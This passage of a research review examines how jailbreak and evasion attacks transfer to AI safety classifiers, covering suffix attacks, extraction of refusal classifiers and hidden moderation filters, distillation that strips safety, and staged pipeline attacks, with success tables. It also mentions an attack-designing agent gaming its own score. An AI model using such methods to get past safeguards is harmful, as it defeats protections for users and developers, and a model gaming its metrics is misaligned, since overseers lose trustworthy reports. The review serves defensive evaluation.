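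It is also unclear which part of the system stopped the other attempts. GPT-5 ran behind a content filter on Microsoft's Azure service. The researchers write that in many cases the model had started to produce the harmful answer before the filter intercepted it. But according to the refusal message they reproduce, the prompt triggered the block, and a filter that reacts to the prompt may stop a request before the model answers. The message alone is therefore not evidence that GPT-5 had complied. The 18.67% is for the model and the filter together, and GPT-5 alone might have been easier to attack.

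The paper also gives a mathematical argument that coherent suffixes guarantee transfer between models. But more than four-fifths of the requests failed on GPT-5, so the guarantee is of little practical use for such a system, whether because its assumptions fail or because the filter intervened.

As with the older test sets, an attack can count as successful here without producing dangerous help. In one of the paper's examples, an open model was asked to claim that cigarettes are healthy and replied with an openly sarcastic defence of smoking. Lian and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model to judge whether each answer carried out the request, and an answer can easily do that for a request like this one without giving anyone new information.

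### Text that fools a small classifier

These attacks all aimed to make a guarded model answer. An attacker who must also get past a hidden safety classifier might prepare that part of the attack on a small open classifier. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested how well text that fools one such classifier transfers to other systems.

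Leong started with DeBERTa, a small open language model, trained to score requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), with a threshold of 0.5. Leong used its weights to run GCG, searching for suffixes that lowered the scores of 100 harmful requests. The attack changed the classification from unsafe to safe for 47 of them. Two more had scored as safe from the start, so the classifier let through 49 texts in total.

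Leong then asked 20 frontier models from four providers to rate the risk of each request, with and without its suffix. The suffixes had lowered DeBERTa's score from around 0.95 to below 0.05, but they changed the typical frontier model's average rating by about 0.035. Adding the suffix's characters in random order also made little difference for most models. The ratings seem to have depended mostly on the request itself.

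There were exceptions to the averages. In 59 of the 980 pairs of a request and a model, the model rated the plain request as unsafe and the attacked one as safe. Most of these were large drops, and one request got past eight of the 20 models. Some of the 59 may reflect unstable ratings rather than transfer, since adding any text can change a model's rating. Even if all 59 were transfer, they are 6% of the pairs, compared with 47% of requests on the classifier that Leong attacked directly.

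The suffixes' failure on frontier models may not be surprising, since those models are much larger than DeBERTa, but the suffixes also failed on models closer to its size. Leong tried 50 texts that had fooled DeBERTa on Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, and none changed its verdict. With 50 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. Some suffixes did lower the probability that Llama Guard assigned to "unsafe", for example from about 0.99 to 0.81, which in terms of the linear case is a move in the right direction but far too small to change the verdict.

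Leong also tried ten successful attack texts on four versions of a larger DeBERTa classifier, saved at different points in its training. One would expect such versions to share more mistakes than almost any other pair of models. Of the 40 results, 14 fell below the threshold, but in 12 of those the version had already scored the request as safe without any suffix. In the other 28 cases, the version had scored the request as unsafe without a suffix, and the attack changed that verdict in two.

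The transfer rate is 7% counting only the two, but would have been 35% counting all 14. The same problem affects any transfer test whose target already misses some of the harmful requests, including the tests on GPT-4.1. The 28 cases use only ten attack texts, so the 7% is very uncertain.

These results go against the expectation, drawn from image classifiers, that attacks should transfer more easily to a safety classifier than to the model it protects. One possible reason is that a small classifier's verdict is too easy to change. If an oddity of that classifier is enough to change it, the attack need not exploit any weakness that other models share. A suffix that makes several different chat models answer a request has to exploit something more general.

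Leong's preprint has a single author, and the frontier models it tested were following a short instruction to rate risk, which differs from running a deployed filter. The lightweight first-stage classifiers in some commercial systems may resemble DeBERTa more than they resemble a frontier model. The failures on Llama Guard and among the versions of DeBERTa suggest that even this similarity would not make attacks transfer easily, at least when the attacker optimizes on a single proxy.

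Leong was mainly interested in using the lack of transfer for defence. An attack that fools only one of two classifiers makes them disagree, so a large disagreement is a sign of an attack. Comparing DeBERTa with Llama Guard flagged 37 of the 49 texts that DeBERTa had let through. When random text of the same length replaced the optimized suffixes, the comparison flagged only six.

An attacker who has the weights of both classifiers can optimize against both at once. In a small test on two versions of the larger DeBERTa, this attack fooled both classifiers on six of the 13 requests that both had first scored as unsafe. The defence is therefore most useful when the attacker can't copy the second classifier.

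### Transfer of a method instead of a text

Researchers use "transfer" in two senses. An attack text transfers if someone prepares it on one model and it works unchanged on another. An attack method transfers if an algorithm developed on one model also succeeds when someone runs it again on another. Rerunning the algorithm can require full access to the target, so the second kind of transfer does not by itself threaten a closed system.

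*Claudini* (2026) is a prominent case of the second kind. The project had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 working as a coding agent, invent new algorithms for finding adversarial suffixes. An agent began with the code and results of more than 30 published methods. It then repeatedly proposed a new algorithm, tested it and reviewed the outcome, usually for around a hundred rounds. The agents wrote programs that use a model's gradients to search for attack texts, rather than writing the texts themselves.

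One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that decides whether a message is safe under a given safety policy. The agent developed its algorithms directly on this model, not on a surrogate, using a single harmful request. The team then ran the finished algorithms on the same weights, looking for suffixes that would produce a verdict of "safe" for 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best algorithm succeeded on 80% of them, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. A second, independent run of the whole process reached 75%.

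The other experiment did use surrogates. The agent developed algorithms on three small open models by trying to make them output a random sequence of tokens. The team then tested the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is only supposed to read. The goal was to make it output one fixed, harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. The best algorithms succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best published method reached 82% after automatic tuning.

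The agent had never worked on Meta-SecAlign or on prompt injection, so the algorithm carried over to a new model and a new task. But the team produced each attack text by running the algorithm afresh on Meta-SecAlign, with access to its weights, rather than taking the text from the surrogates. Every attack in both experiments therefore used the target's weights, although the algorithm in the second was designed without them. The paper acknowledges that its methods work only with gradient access to the target.

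The result matters most directly for companies that use an open-weight classifier as a safeguard. If a company deploys GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B unchanged and an attacker identifies it, the attacker can run the search on an exact copy, even if the company hides the rest of the system.

Better algorithms would help an attacker less directly when the classifier is hidden, by making attacks on a surrogate more effective. The agents improved on the published methods mostly by combining ideas from several of them and adjusting the settings, which suggests that existing attacks on surrogates could be made stronger without new ideas. A developer who tests a safeguard only with the published versions may therefore overestimate how well it resists attack.

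*Claudini* leaves open whether a more effective search on a surrogate also produces text that works better on a closed target. The RAILS experiments give some reason to doubt this, since the suffixes best adapted to Llama 2 were not the ones that worked best on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Gemini. One of the agents had a similar problem. After running out of real improvements, it began to improve its score by other means, such as starting each search from its previous best suffix. Its score on the training request got much better, but the gains did not carry over to new requests.

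## Extracting the safety classifier inside an aligned model

Attackers who use an open model as a surrogate normally attack the whole model, but Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Alignment*, attack only part of it. They study aligned models, which are trained to follow rules such as refusing harmful requests. They hypothesize that this training creates a classifier inside the network that sorts requests into safe and unsafe, and so determines whether the model refuses. If so, an attacker could extract the part containing the classifier and use it as a surrogate for the whole model.

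This embedded classifier is different from the separate safety classifiers in a safeguard pipeline. Fooling it gets the guarded model to answer, but the attacker still has to get past the input and output classifiers.

### Evidence for an embedded classifier

Aligned models represent harmful and harmless requests differently. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (2024) found that a simple linear classifier could tell the two apart from several models' internal states, with at least 90% accuracy after the early layers. In Llama 2's chat model, the two kinds of request formed separate groups, while in Alpaca, which had no safety training, they were mixed. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports strong linear separation in the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek families and in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models.

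There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) considers training a model to comply with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones. It proves that if a model learned this perfectly, a simple classifier built from its response probabilities would always label requests correctly. Real models fall short of that ideal, as successful jailbreaks show.

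But a model can contain information about harm without using it to decide whether to refuse. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested this by removing a single direction associated with refusal from models' internal states. Command-R then refused fewer harmful requests, as did Mistral and Llama to a lesser extent, while Qwen and Gemma refused more. In every model, the strength of the signal along this direction still helped predict whether the model would make an unsafe call to an outside tool. So the direction can be a good predictor of a model's behavior even where it isn't the main cause.

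The decision may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two directions, one separating refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones and the other separating refused harmless requests from answered harmless ones. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.10. If refusing harmful requests and mistakenly refusing harmless ones depend on different features, the embedded classifier may be several mechanisms with similar results.

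### Building and scoring the candidates

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues build a series of candidate classifiers because they don't assume they know where in the network the classifier is. Each candidate keeps only the layers from the start of the network up to some point. They attach a small classification layer to each candidate and train it to predict, from the internal state at that point, whether the full model would refuse. Comparing candidates of different sizes gives an idea of how much of the network is needed for that decision.

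On ordinary inputs, they score each candidate with the F1 score, which measures how well its "unsafe" verdicts match the model's refusals. Let a be the number of requests that the candidate flags and the model refuses, b the number that the candidate flags but the model answers, and c the number that the candidate passes but the model refuses. Then

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c).

A perfect match has an F1 score of 1, or 100%. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 requests, and a candidate flags 45 of those and 10 others. The candidate's F1 score is 90/105, or about 86%. Unlike agreement, F1 does not count requests that both let through.

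The best candidates scored above 80% with as little as 20% of the model. How strongly this suggests that the decision happens early in the network depends on how often the model refuses. If it refuses a share r of the requests, a candidate that flags everything scores 2r/(1 + r), which is 67% when r is 50%. Llama 2 refused about 71% of the requests in OR-Bench, a test set that includes many harmless requests that sound harmful. Flagging everything would therefore score 83%, and a candidate for Llama 2 has to do clearly better than that on OR-Bench for its score to count as evidence.

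A high score would not be conclusive either, because the added layer may have learned to use information that the rest of the model does not. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues therefore also tested whether adversarial inputs transferred between the candidates and the full model. They gave the candidates texts that they had optimized against the full model, which should also fool any candidate that contains the model's classifier. They then optimized texts against the candidates and tried them on the full model. Success in this second test is stronger evidence, because the attack has to change something that the full model uses.

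### Attacking half of Llama 2

Attacks on a candidate containing half of Llama 2 transferred to the full model 70% of the time, while direct attacks on the full model succeeded 22% of the time. Attacking the candidate also needed about half the memory and half the running time. The paper is inconsistent about whether the best success rate exceeded 70% for three of the models or for all of them.

An attack counts as successful here if the model does not refuse, which is a weaker standard than requiring a harmful answer. This standard greatly inflated the score in the tests of translated requests, and it probably also favours the attack on the candidate. That attack only has to make a request look safe, which it can do by garbling the request until the model can no longer identify its meaning. The model may then give a useless reply, which still counts as a success.

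The 22% is also a low baseline. One search method achieved it against the full model, and other methods have done far better against Llama 2. RAILS, for example, succeeded on most requests when Nurlanov and colleagues optimized it directly on Llama 2. The result is good evidence that this kind of search works better on half of the model than on all of it, but it does not show that the full model is hard to attack by other means.

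### A better objective or an easier search

An attacker surprisingly does better with only part of the target model, possibly because the two attacks have different objectives. The attack on the full model tries to make it open with an agreeable phrase, which doesn't reliably lead to a harmful answer. The attack on the candidate lowers the "unsafe" score, which may be closer to what determines whether the model refuses.

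The search might also be easier, as it seems to have been when Lian and colleagues attacked Llama 2 through Vicuna. A classifier's score may change gradually where the probability of one phrase barely changes, which would give the search more guidance. A shorter network could also help, since the gradient passes through fewer layers.

Needing less compute probably does not by itself explain the higher success rate. Each search step should take roughly half as long on half of the layers, so the halved running time suggests that the two attacks took about the same number of steps. The attacker could use the time saved to search longer, but that would be a further advantage. That leaves two differences between the half-size candidate and the full model, their objective and their depth. A candidate that keeps every layer isolates the effect of the objective, because it has the same depth as the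 full model.

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence on the objective by testing whether a fine-tuned model inherits the weaknesses of the model it came from. The researchers fine-tuned each of eight openly released chat models separately on five datasets of general instructions, coding or school mathematics. They prepared attacks on each released model (the parent) without access to its fine-tuned versions (the derivatives), then tried those attacks on the derivatives. They tested 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if it drew a harmful answer from both parent and derivative.

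The table gives the average success rate across each parent's five derivatives. AutoDAN is an older method that repeatedly varies a text and keeps the versions most likely to produce the wanted answer. Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), the team's own method, searches in a similar way but aims for changes in the parent's internal state that are associated with successful jailbreaks and with transfer to derivatives.

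| Parent | GCG on the derivative | GCG on the parent | AutoDAN on the derivative | AutoDAN on the parent | PGP on the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 15.8% | 6.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 47.0% | 19.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 100.0% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 82.0% | 52.4% | 71.0% |
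| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 89.4% | 60.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 28.2% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 87.4% | 50.4% | 85.6% |

PGP outperformed AutoDAN on every parent, by 63 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and by 10 for DeepSeek. Because both search in similar ways, most of the gain probably comes from what PGP optimizes. For four of the eight parents, PGP also beat both older attacks even when they had access to the derivative's own weights. A transfer attack with a good objective can therefore beat a direct attack with a poor one, similar to how the attack on half of Llama 2 beat the attack on the whole model.

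However, Tan and colleagues gave PGP an advantage over AutoDAN by using the other four derivatives of the same parent to learn which internal changes go with transfer. SCAV, the method from the 2024 work on Llama 2 and Alpaca, is closer to the embedded-classifier idea because it targets a linear classifier fitted to a model's internal states. Run on Llama 2 7B and tried on its derivatives, SCAV succeeded on 28.0% of requests, only slightly more than GCG's 24.4%. On DeepSeek it reached 76.4%, against GCG's 17.2%, but AutoDAN did just as well there with the ordinary objective. Targeting an internal classifier therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain, especially on Llama 2, the model behind the 70% figure.

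### Whether related models share the classifier

Extracting a candidate classifier requires the target model's weights, so nobody outside the developer can do it to a closed model. The method threatens a closed system only if a related open-weight model contains much the same classifier as the guarded model.

The results for derivatives are the best evidence that closely related models share weaknesses. Tan and colleagues found that GCG attacks prepared on a derivative's own parent transferred significantly better than attacks prepared on unrelated models. Still, GCG run on the parent had only between about a third and just over half the success rate of GCG run on the derivative itself. Knowing the parent did not always help. A version of GCG that used several surrogates and no knowledge of the parent succeeded on 40.2% of requests to the Llama 2 7B derivatives, though it did very badly on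 most of the other derivatives.

Tan and colleagues also tried to predict, from the parent's internal states alone, whether a jailbreak would work on a derivative that the predictor had never seen. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy levelled off at around 75% from about the fifteenth of its 32 layers. That is close to the halfway point where Noirot Ferrand and colleagues cut the same model, and is consistent with the relevant features having formed by then. The significance of the 75% accuracy depends on how many of the jailbreaks transferred, since a predictor that always predicted failure would be just as accurate if only a quarter did.

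The researchers made all of these derivatives in the laboratory from parent models that already had safety training. This closely resembles the situation of a company that fine-tunes an open chat model for its own product, but not that of a developer that trains its own model and keeps the weights private, even if that developer has released other models.

A shared developer may do little to help attacks transfer from a surrogate to its target. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) prepared attacks on Llama 2 7B and tried them on larger models, using 50 requests. The attacks transferred well to several of these models but worst to Llama 3.1 405B, although Meta made both Llama models. Even the most resistant GPT model was more vulnerable. Hermes 3, which another team fine-tuned from the same base model as Llama 3.1 405B but without safety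 training, did not show the same resistance. The paper attributes the resistance to Meta's extensive safety training. This suggests that a surrogate and its target need to share safety training, which an outsider usually can't check.

Other studies find that even unrelated models organise refusal in similar ways. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped the refusal direction from one model into another with a different architecture and found that the two matched after a rotation. Removing the mapped direction made the second model easier to jailbreak, while removing a random direction mapped in the same way had much less effect. In *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, Cristofano (2026) transferred refusal-weakening changes from one model to another in eight pairs, including one with GPT-OSS-20B, without using examples of the second model's refusals. These results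 make it more plausible that a closed model has a classifier like an open model's. But someone who can only send requests can't use either method, because the first needs internal states from both models and the second alters the target model.

*NeuroStrike* (2025) comes closer to an attack on closed systems. It identifies small groups of neurons that enforce safety and finds that they carry over between variants of a model. It reports high success rates on more than 30 open-weight and proprietary models, including in black-box tests. Success on a proprietary model does not prove that the model has the same neurons, since many jailbreaks work on models that differ internally.

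An attacker who has no open model closely related to the target could try to train one to imitate it. Angell and colleagues trained one open model to imitate another from a different family, using only the target's answers to harmless requests. Even so, white-box attacks developed on the imitation transferred to the target better than attacks developed on the same model before this training.

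## Training a copy of a hidden safety classifier from its verdicts

An attacker who has no ready-made surrogate for a hidden classifier can send it inputs, record its verdicts and train a copy on them, a method called model extraction. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe an attacker who can query a commercial model without knowing its weights or training data, and who wants a copy that agrees with it on nearly all inputs of interest. They list evasion among the motives, since an attacker can use a copy of a spam or malware filter to find inputs that the filter misses.

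### What scores and verdicts reveal

Copying is much easier when the target returns scores. Logistic regression, a simple and common classifier, takes the weighted sum w·x from the earlier linear case, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can reverse the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

Each scored query therefore gives one linear equation. A classifier with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries determine it exactly if the equations are linearly independent.

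Suppose d = 2, the hidden weights are 1 and 3, and the constant is −2. The attacker queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receives the scores 0.119, 0.269 and 0.731. Reversing the conversion gives −2, −1 and 1. The first number is the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 1 and 3. Querying (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would not have revealed the second weight, because the second feature never varies. Ordinary inputs could not reveal the difference in the earlier linear example for the same reason.

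If the target instead reveals only whether it blocks an input, which it does when the sum is above zero, the same three queries return pass, pass and block. Infinitely many classifiers fit those verdicts, but the attacker can still find the boundary. The target passes (0, 0) and blocks (5, 0), so the boundary lies between them, and ten more queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, place it within 0.005 of 2. Ten queries along the other axis place it near 0.67. These two points determine the boundary line, which takes 23 queries instead of three. They don't determine the weights, because doubling both weights and the constant leaves every verdict unchanged, but an attacker who only wants to evade the classifier needs just the boundary.

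Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models exactly with an average of 41 queries when the target returned confidence scores. When it returned only verdicts, a search for the decision boundary needed about 2,050. They also trained a copy on the verdicts collected so far, queried the points where the copy was least certain, and retrained it, which took 827 queries to reach agreement above 99%. For small neural networks with about 1,100 parameters, 5,410 queries with scores gave agreement above 99.9%, while 108,200 queries with only verdicts gave 99.2% on ordinary test inputs.

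A safety classifier for text has far more parameters than these networks, and an attacker can only submit text, which the classifier converts into features in a way the attacker doesn't know. The boundary search fails under this restriction, but on linear models retraining worked about as well as before. The later studies of language systems also train copies instead of solving for weights.

### Imitating commercial chat systems

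Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, tried to copy the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. They assumed that a separate guardrail filters each model's output, but with only black-box access they saw just the final answers, which reflect the model's own safety training as well as any filter.

In one version of the attack, the copy learned to reproduce each commercial system's answers to jailbreak and prompt-injection texts. In the other, which generally worked better, the copy wrote the answers and the commercial system rated them from 0 to 6 for safety and quality. The copy was then trained to earn higher ratings, with extra training on the texts where it differed most from the commercial system. These ratings came from the chat system rather than its filter, which might have decided differently,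 so the study did not copy a classifier from that classifier's verdicts.

The "rule matching rate" above 0.92 reported in the abstract comes from a multiple-choice test of values covering nine ethical and philosophical dimensions. The test does not measure which requests a filter blocks. Many models with safety training would probably choose the same options, so it is hard to know how much the copying contributed without a score for Llama 3.1 from before the attack.

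The copy looks less accurate when its answers are compared with ChatGPT's. On the jailbreak texts, an open safety classifier gave ChatGPT's answers an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the copy's answers 0.201, about eight times as high. The best rival extraction method scored 0.254. On prompt injections, the scores were closer, at 0.164 for ChatGPT and 0.219 for the copy. Even equal averages would not mean that both systems refused the same requests.

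Yao and colleagues also tested how well the copies separated harmful from harmless inputs. The ChatGPT copy classified 90% of the inputs in the jailbreak test correctly and caught 85% of the harmful ones. These figures seem to compare the copy's verdicts with the dataset's labels rather than with ChatGPT's verdicts. If so, the paper doesn't measure how often a copy agrees with its target.

The researchers argue that a copy would make later jailbreaks easier, but they did not optimize an attack against a copy and then try it on the commercial system. Their "transferability" test instead measures whether a copy trained on jailbreaks can recognize prompt injections, and vice versa. The study supports the claim that an outsider can cheaply train a model that resembles a commercial system in some respects, but not that such a model is a useful surrogate for an attack.

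The attack cost less than $85 in API fees per system, over about 600 rounds of training. The paper doesn't give the total number of queries, so it is hard to judge whether a developer would have noticed the attack.

### Proxies for two moderation services

*DualBreach* (Huang, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to copying a hidden classifier. It trains proxies for OpenAI's and Google's moderation services, which classify text directly, with no guarded model in between. The services return harm categories as well as a verdict, so the attacker learns more than from a verdict alone. Training the proxies to predict those categories took 1,100 queries to OpenAI's service and 1,600 to Google's, up to 96% fewer than the full training set would have needed. The attack then searches for text that lowers the proxy's "unsafe" score and makes an open language model likely to comply.

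In the paper's best-known result, the attack succeeded on 93.67% of requests to GPT-4, with an average of 1.77 queries per success. This result does not depend on a trained proxy, because the classifier protecting GPT-4 in that test was Llama Guard 3, whose weights are public.

The table shows how many plain harmful requests got past each real service and past a proxy trained on a small, varied selection of texts. Each test set has 100 requests.

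| Test set | OpenAI's service | OpenAI proxy | Google's service | Google proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 94 | 100 | 30 | 61 |
| DNA | 86 | 94 | 46 | 70 |
| HarmBench | 99 | 100 | 47 | 73 |

The OpenAI proxy's apparent accuracy shows little, because the real service let nearly everything through and a proxy that never blocked anything would look just as accurate. Google's service is a better test, and its proxy let through far more harmful requests than the service itself did. An attacker relying on that proxy would often expect a text to pass when the real service would still block it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the proxies were skewed because Google's service provides no definite threshold.

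Similar pass rates would not be enough either, because two classifiers that each let through 45 of 100 requests could disagree on up to 90 of them.

The researchers also ran the attack without a trained proxy, optimizing the texts against Llama Guard 3 and testing them on the other classifiers. On the three test sets, 45, 43 and 41 of the attack texts passed Google's service, compared with 30, 46 and 47 of the plain requests, so the attack helped on one set and did slightly worse than no attack on the other two. Against Llama Guard 3 itself, most of the gain came from rewriting the requests before any optimization. Rewriting alone got 97, 100 and 89 of them through, and optimizing changed these figures by at most two. It is therefore hard to credit the attack's success to having a good model of the classifier.

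### Predicting which prompts will succeed

A copy may be useful to an attacker even if it can't reproduce verdicts. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, trained a small model to predict which of two prompts for the same harmful question would succeed more often. Their targets were GPT-4o-mini, a Qwen model and Llama 3 8B. For each target, they wrote 75 versions of each of 80 questions and sent every version 20 times, a total of 120,000 queries per target. They trained on 60 of the questions and tested on the other 20, leaving out pairs of prompts with similar success rates.

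Given two prompts for GPT-4o-mini, the small model was right 91.1% of the time about which drew fewer short refusals and 69.2% of the time about which drew more harmful answers. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on harmful answers was higher, at 83.1%, for new prompts about questions in the training set, because much of what the model had learned was specific to those questions. All the prompts also came from one type of attack.

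Predicting success rates directly worked worse, with an accuracy of only about 60%. The rates differ widely by subject, so a model trained to predict them has to learn each subject's typical rate as well as the effect of the wording, a problem that ranking avoids.

Unlike Yao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used the predictions against the original systems. Trying prompts in the predicted order reduced the expected number of queries before the first success by between 62% and 88%. The largest absolute reduction was for Qwen, from 126.8 queries to 16.2. This is evidence that a trained model can make attacks on its target more efficient, although the model was used only to rank existing prompts, not to optimize new ones.

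The 60 training questions took 90,000 queries. Even at Qwen's saving of about 111 queries per question, an attacker would need to ask over 800 questions to save more queries than training used. A smaller training set might work nearly as well, but the study does not establish how small it could be.

### A copy that lost its original's safeguards

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied a whole model instead of a classifier. They sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

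They then gave both models 50 harmful medical requests. A safety classifier judged 43 of the copy's answers unsafe, compared with 33 of Meditron's and 23 of Llama 3's before the training. The copy and Meditron received the same verdict on 40 requests (80%). These totals imply that in all ten disagreements, Meditron's answer was safe and the copy's was not. The copy therefore answered safely on only seven of the 17 requests that Meditron answered safely. An attacker needs a surrogate that is accurate on those 17, since they are the requests that still require an attack on Meditron. The other ten would appear to need no attack on the copy, because it already answers them unsafely.

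The absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison. According to the paper, Meditron gave a substantive answer to only seven of the requests (14%), yet 33 of its answers counted as unsafe. At least 26 of the unsafe answers were therefore not substantive, which suggests that the safety classifier often flagged answers for their subject rather than for any help they gave. On 5,000 automatically generated harmful prompts, the copy again gave unsafe answers more often than Meditron (65% compared with 49%).

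The paper also claims that the copy reproduced Meditron's medical ability, but its own measurements only weakly support this. By one standard measure of similarity in meaning, Llama 3 was closer to Meditron before training (0.495) than after it (0.416). The score on a second measure rose slightly, from 0.320 to 0.348.

This result is compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding that training on a target's harmless answers made attacks transfer better. A copy can come to represent requests more as its target does without learning when the target refuses. Attacks built on the copy might then transfer better than before, but the copy's refusals would be a poor guide to whether the attacks had worked on the target.

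### Where errors in a copy come from

A refusal by the guarded model can look the same as a block by the classifier. Suppose a classifier blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses 80 of the remaining 100. An attacker who can't tell the two apart records 980 blocks. Only 8% of the labels are wrong, but the mislabeled requests make up most of those that got past the classifier, which are the best evidence of its gaps.

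A copy of the combined behaviour of the classifier and the model could still be useful, since an attacker has to get past both. But it is harder to learn, because a model may answer a prompt on one try and refuse it on the next. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by repeating every prompt 20 times. They also counted any answer under 300 characters as a refusal, so a brief harmful answer would have been mislabelled. A service that marks classifier blocks separately, as Anthropic's does, removes much of this confusion for attackers as well as customers.

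The choice of inputs is another source of error. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Perez and Sharma report, 10,000 ordinary requests would produce about five refusals. A copy that never blocked anything would be useless, yet it would agree with such a system 99.95% of the time. Of the five datasets that Huang and colleagues used to train their proxies, one concerned safety, and the others contained material such as trivia questions and restaurant reviews. Sending only harmful requests creates the opposite imbalance if the classifier is strong, because it blocks nearly all of them. The most informative inputs are close to the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, but an attacker who doesn't yet know where that boundary is will rarely find them by chance.

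An unknown threshold hinders the attacker less if the copy ranks inputs correctly, as in the linear case, but they must still query the real system to find out when a draft is good enough.

A copy also becomes outdated when the developer changes the classifier. If this happens while the attacker is still collecting verdicts, the training data mixes verdicts from two classifiers. Yao and colleagues recommend changing guardrail policies over time for this reason, but they did not test how quickly a copy would lose its value. The protection may be short-lived if copying is cheap, since an attacker who spent $85 on one copy can afford another.

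### Noticing and limiting the queries

The best evidence on limiting extraction is about withholding scores. In the 2016 experiments, copying a model without scores took about 50 times as many queries for logistic regression and up to 100 times as many for other models, but it was still possible. Charging for queries is a weak deterrent at these volumes, because Tramèr and colleagues estimated that copying a typical logistic regression on Google's service at the time would have cost less than ten cents.

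How easily a service can detect the copying depends on the queries the attacker has to send. Huang and colleagues needed at most 1,600 queries per service, about 1/400 as many as UK AISI used in its direct attack on Anthropic's classifiers. Their training texts were varied and not tied to any single harmful request. An attacker can also use the same copy for many attacks, so 1,100 training queries spread over 1,000 attack texts come to 1.1 per text. Jahan and Sun sent only ordinary medical questions, so a system that looks for harmful content would have found nothing. The volume of their 48,000 queries might stand out, unless the attacker divided them among accounts or the service had many heavy users.

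The queries that Zhang and colleagues sent would be much easier to notice. They asked each harmful question 1,500 times in slightly different forms, a pattern that batch-level monitoring could look for. A service that warns or bans accounts for repeated high-risk requests might respond well before the data was complete. Of the four recent studies, only theirs clearly showed that a trained model helped against its target, so there is less evidence that copies made with less noticeable queries are useful.

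Yao and colleagues suggest monitoring for suspicious sequences of queries and withholding or blurring answers to risky queries, but they tested neither measure. Jahan and Sun propose a prototype detector, DistillGuard++, that looks for signs that a model is a copy with degraded safety behaviour. It might help a developer who finds such a model on the market, but it would not help against an attacker who keeps a proxy classifier private and uses it only to prepare attacks, because the developer would never have the copy to test.

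## A stand-in pipeline compared with the real one

Most of the extraction studies did not test a finished attack on the original classifier. McKenzie and colleagues, from UK AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI, tried both a direct attack and a transfer attack on one complete safeguard pipeline. They built the pipeline from open models so they could decide how much of it to reveal to each attack. Their method, STACK (short for "staged attack"), attacks the pipeline's components in turn.

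### A strict pipeline made of open models

The guarded model was Qwen3-14B, an open chat model with 14 billion parameters. One classifier checked requests and another checked answers. Both were Gemma 2 9B, a general-purpose Google model with no special training for this job. The team gave it instructions and a few worked examples (few-shot prompting), then asked whether each text was harmful. The score was the probability that the classifier gave to "yes" rather than "no".

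To reach the 15% refusal rate, the team set the thresholds on 4,000 benign queries so that the two classifiers refused about equally often. The pipeline blocked any request that scored above 0.047 and any answer that scored above 0.011, so it would have blocked an answer that its classifier rated 98% likely to be harmless.

The main test used ClearHarm, a set of 179 requests for help with biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) explain in *ClearHarm* that many requests in older test sets have an innocent version. One request in StrongREJECT, a general set of 313 harmful requests, asks for a program that posts hate speech on social media. Without the word "hate", it is an ordinary programming question, and the answer would still help someone who wanted to post hate speech. An attack that only rephrases requests can therefore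 score well without obtaining anything a developer would want to withhold. For ClearHarm, the researchers looked for requests that a model should refuse however they are worded.

McKenzie and colleagues first tried three standard attacks not designed for pipelines with classifiers. Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) rephrases a request using persuasion techniques, ReNeLLM rewrites it and places it inside another task, and Best-of-N randomly changes its spelling and capitalization. An attack counted as successful if any of the permitted tries worked. The table gives the attack success rate on ClearHarm for Qwen3-14B behind different classifiers.

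| Classifiers | PAP (40 tries) | ReNeLLM (200 tries) | Best-of-N (1,000 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3, few-shot | 1% | 9% | 0% |
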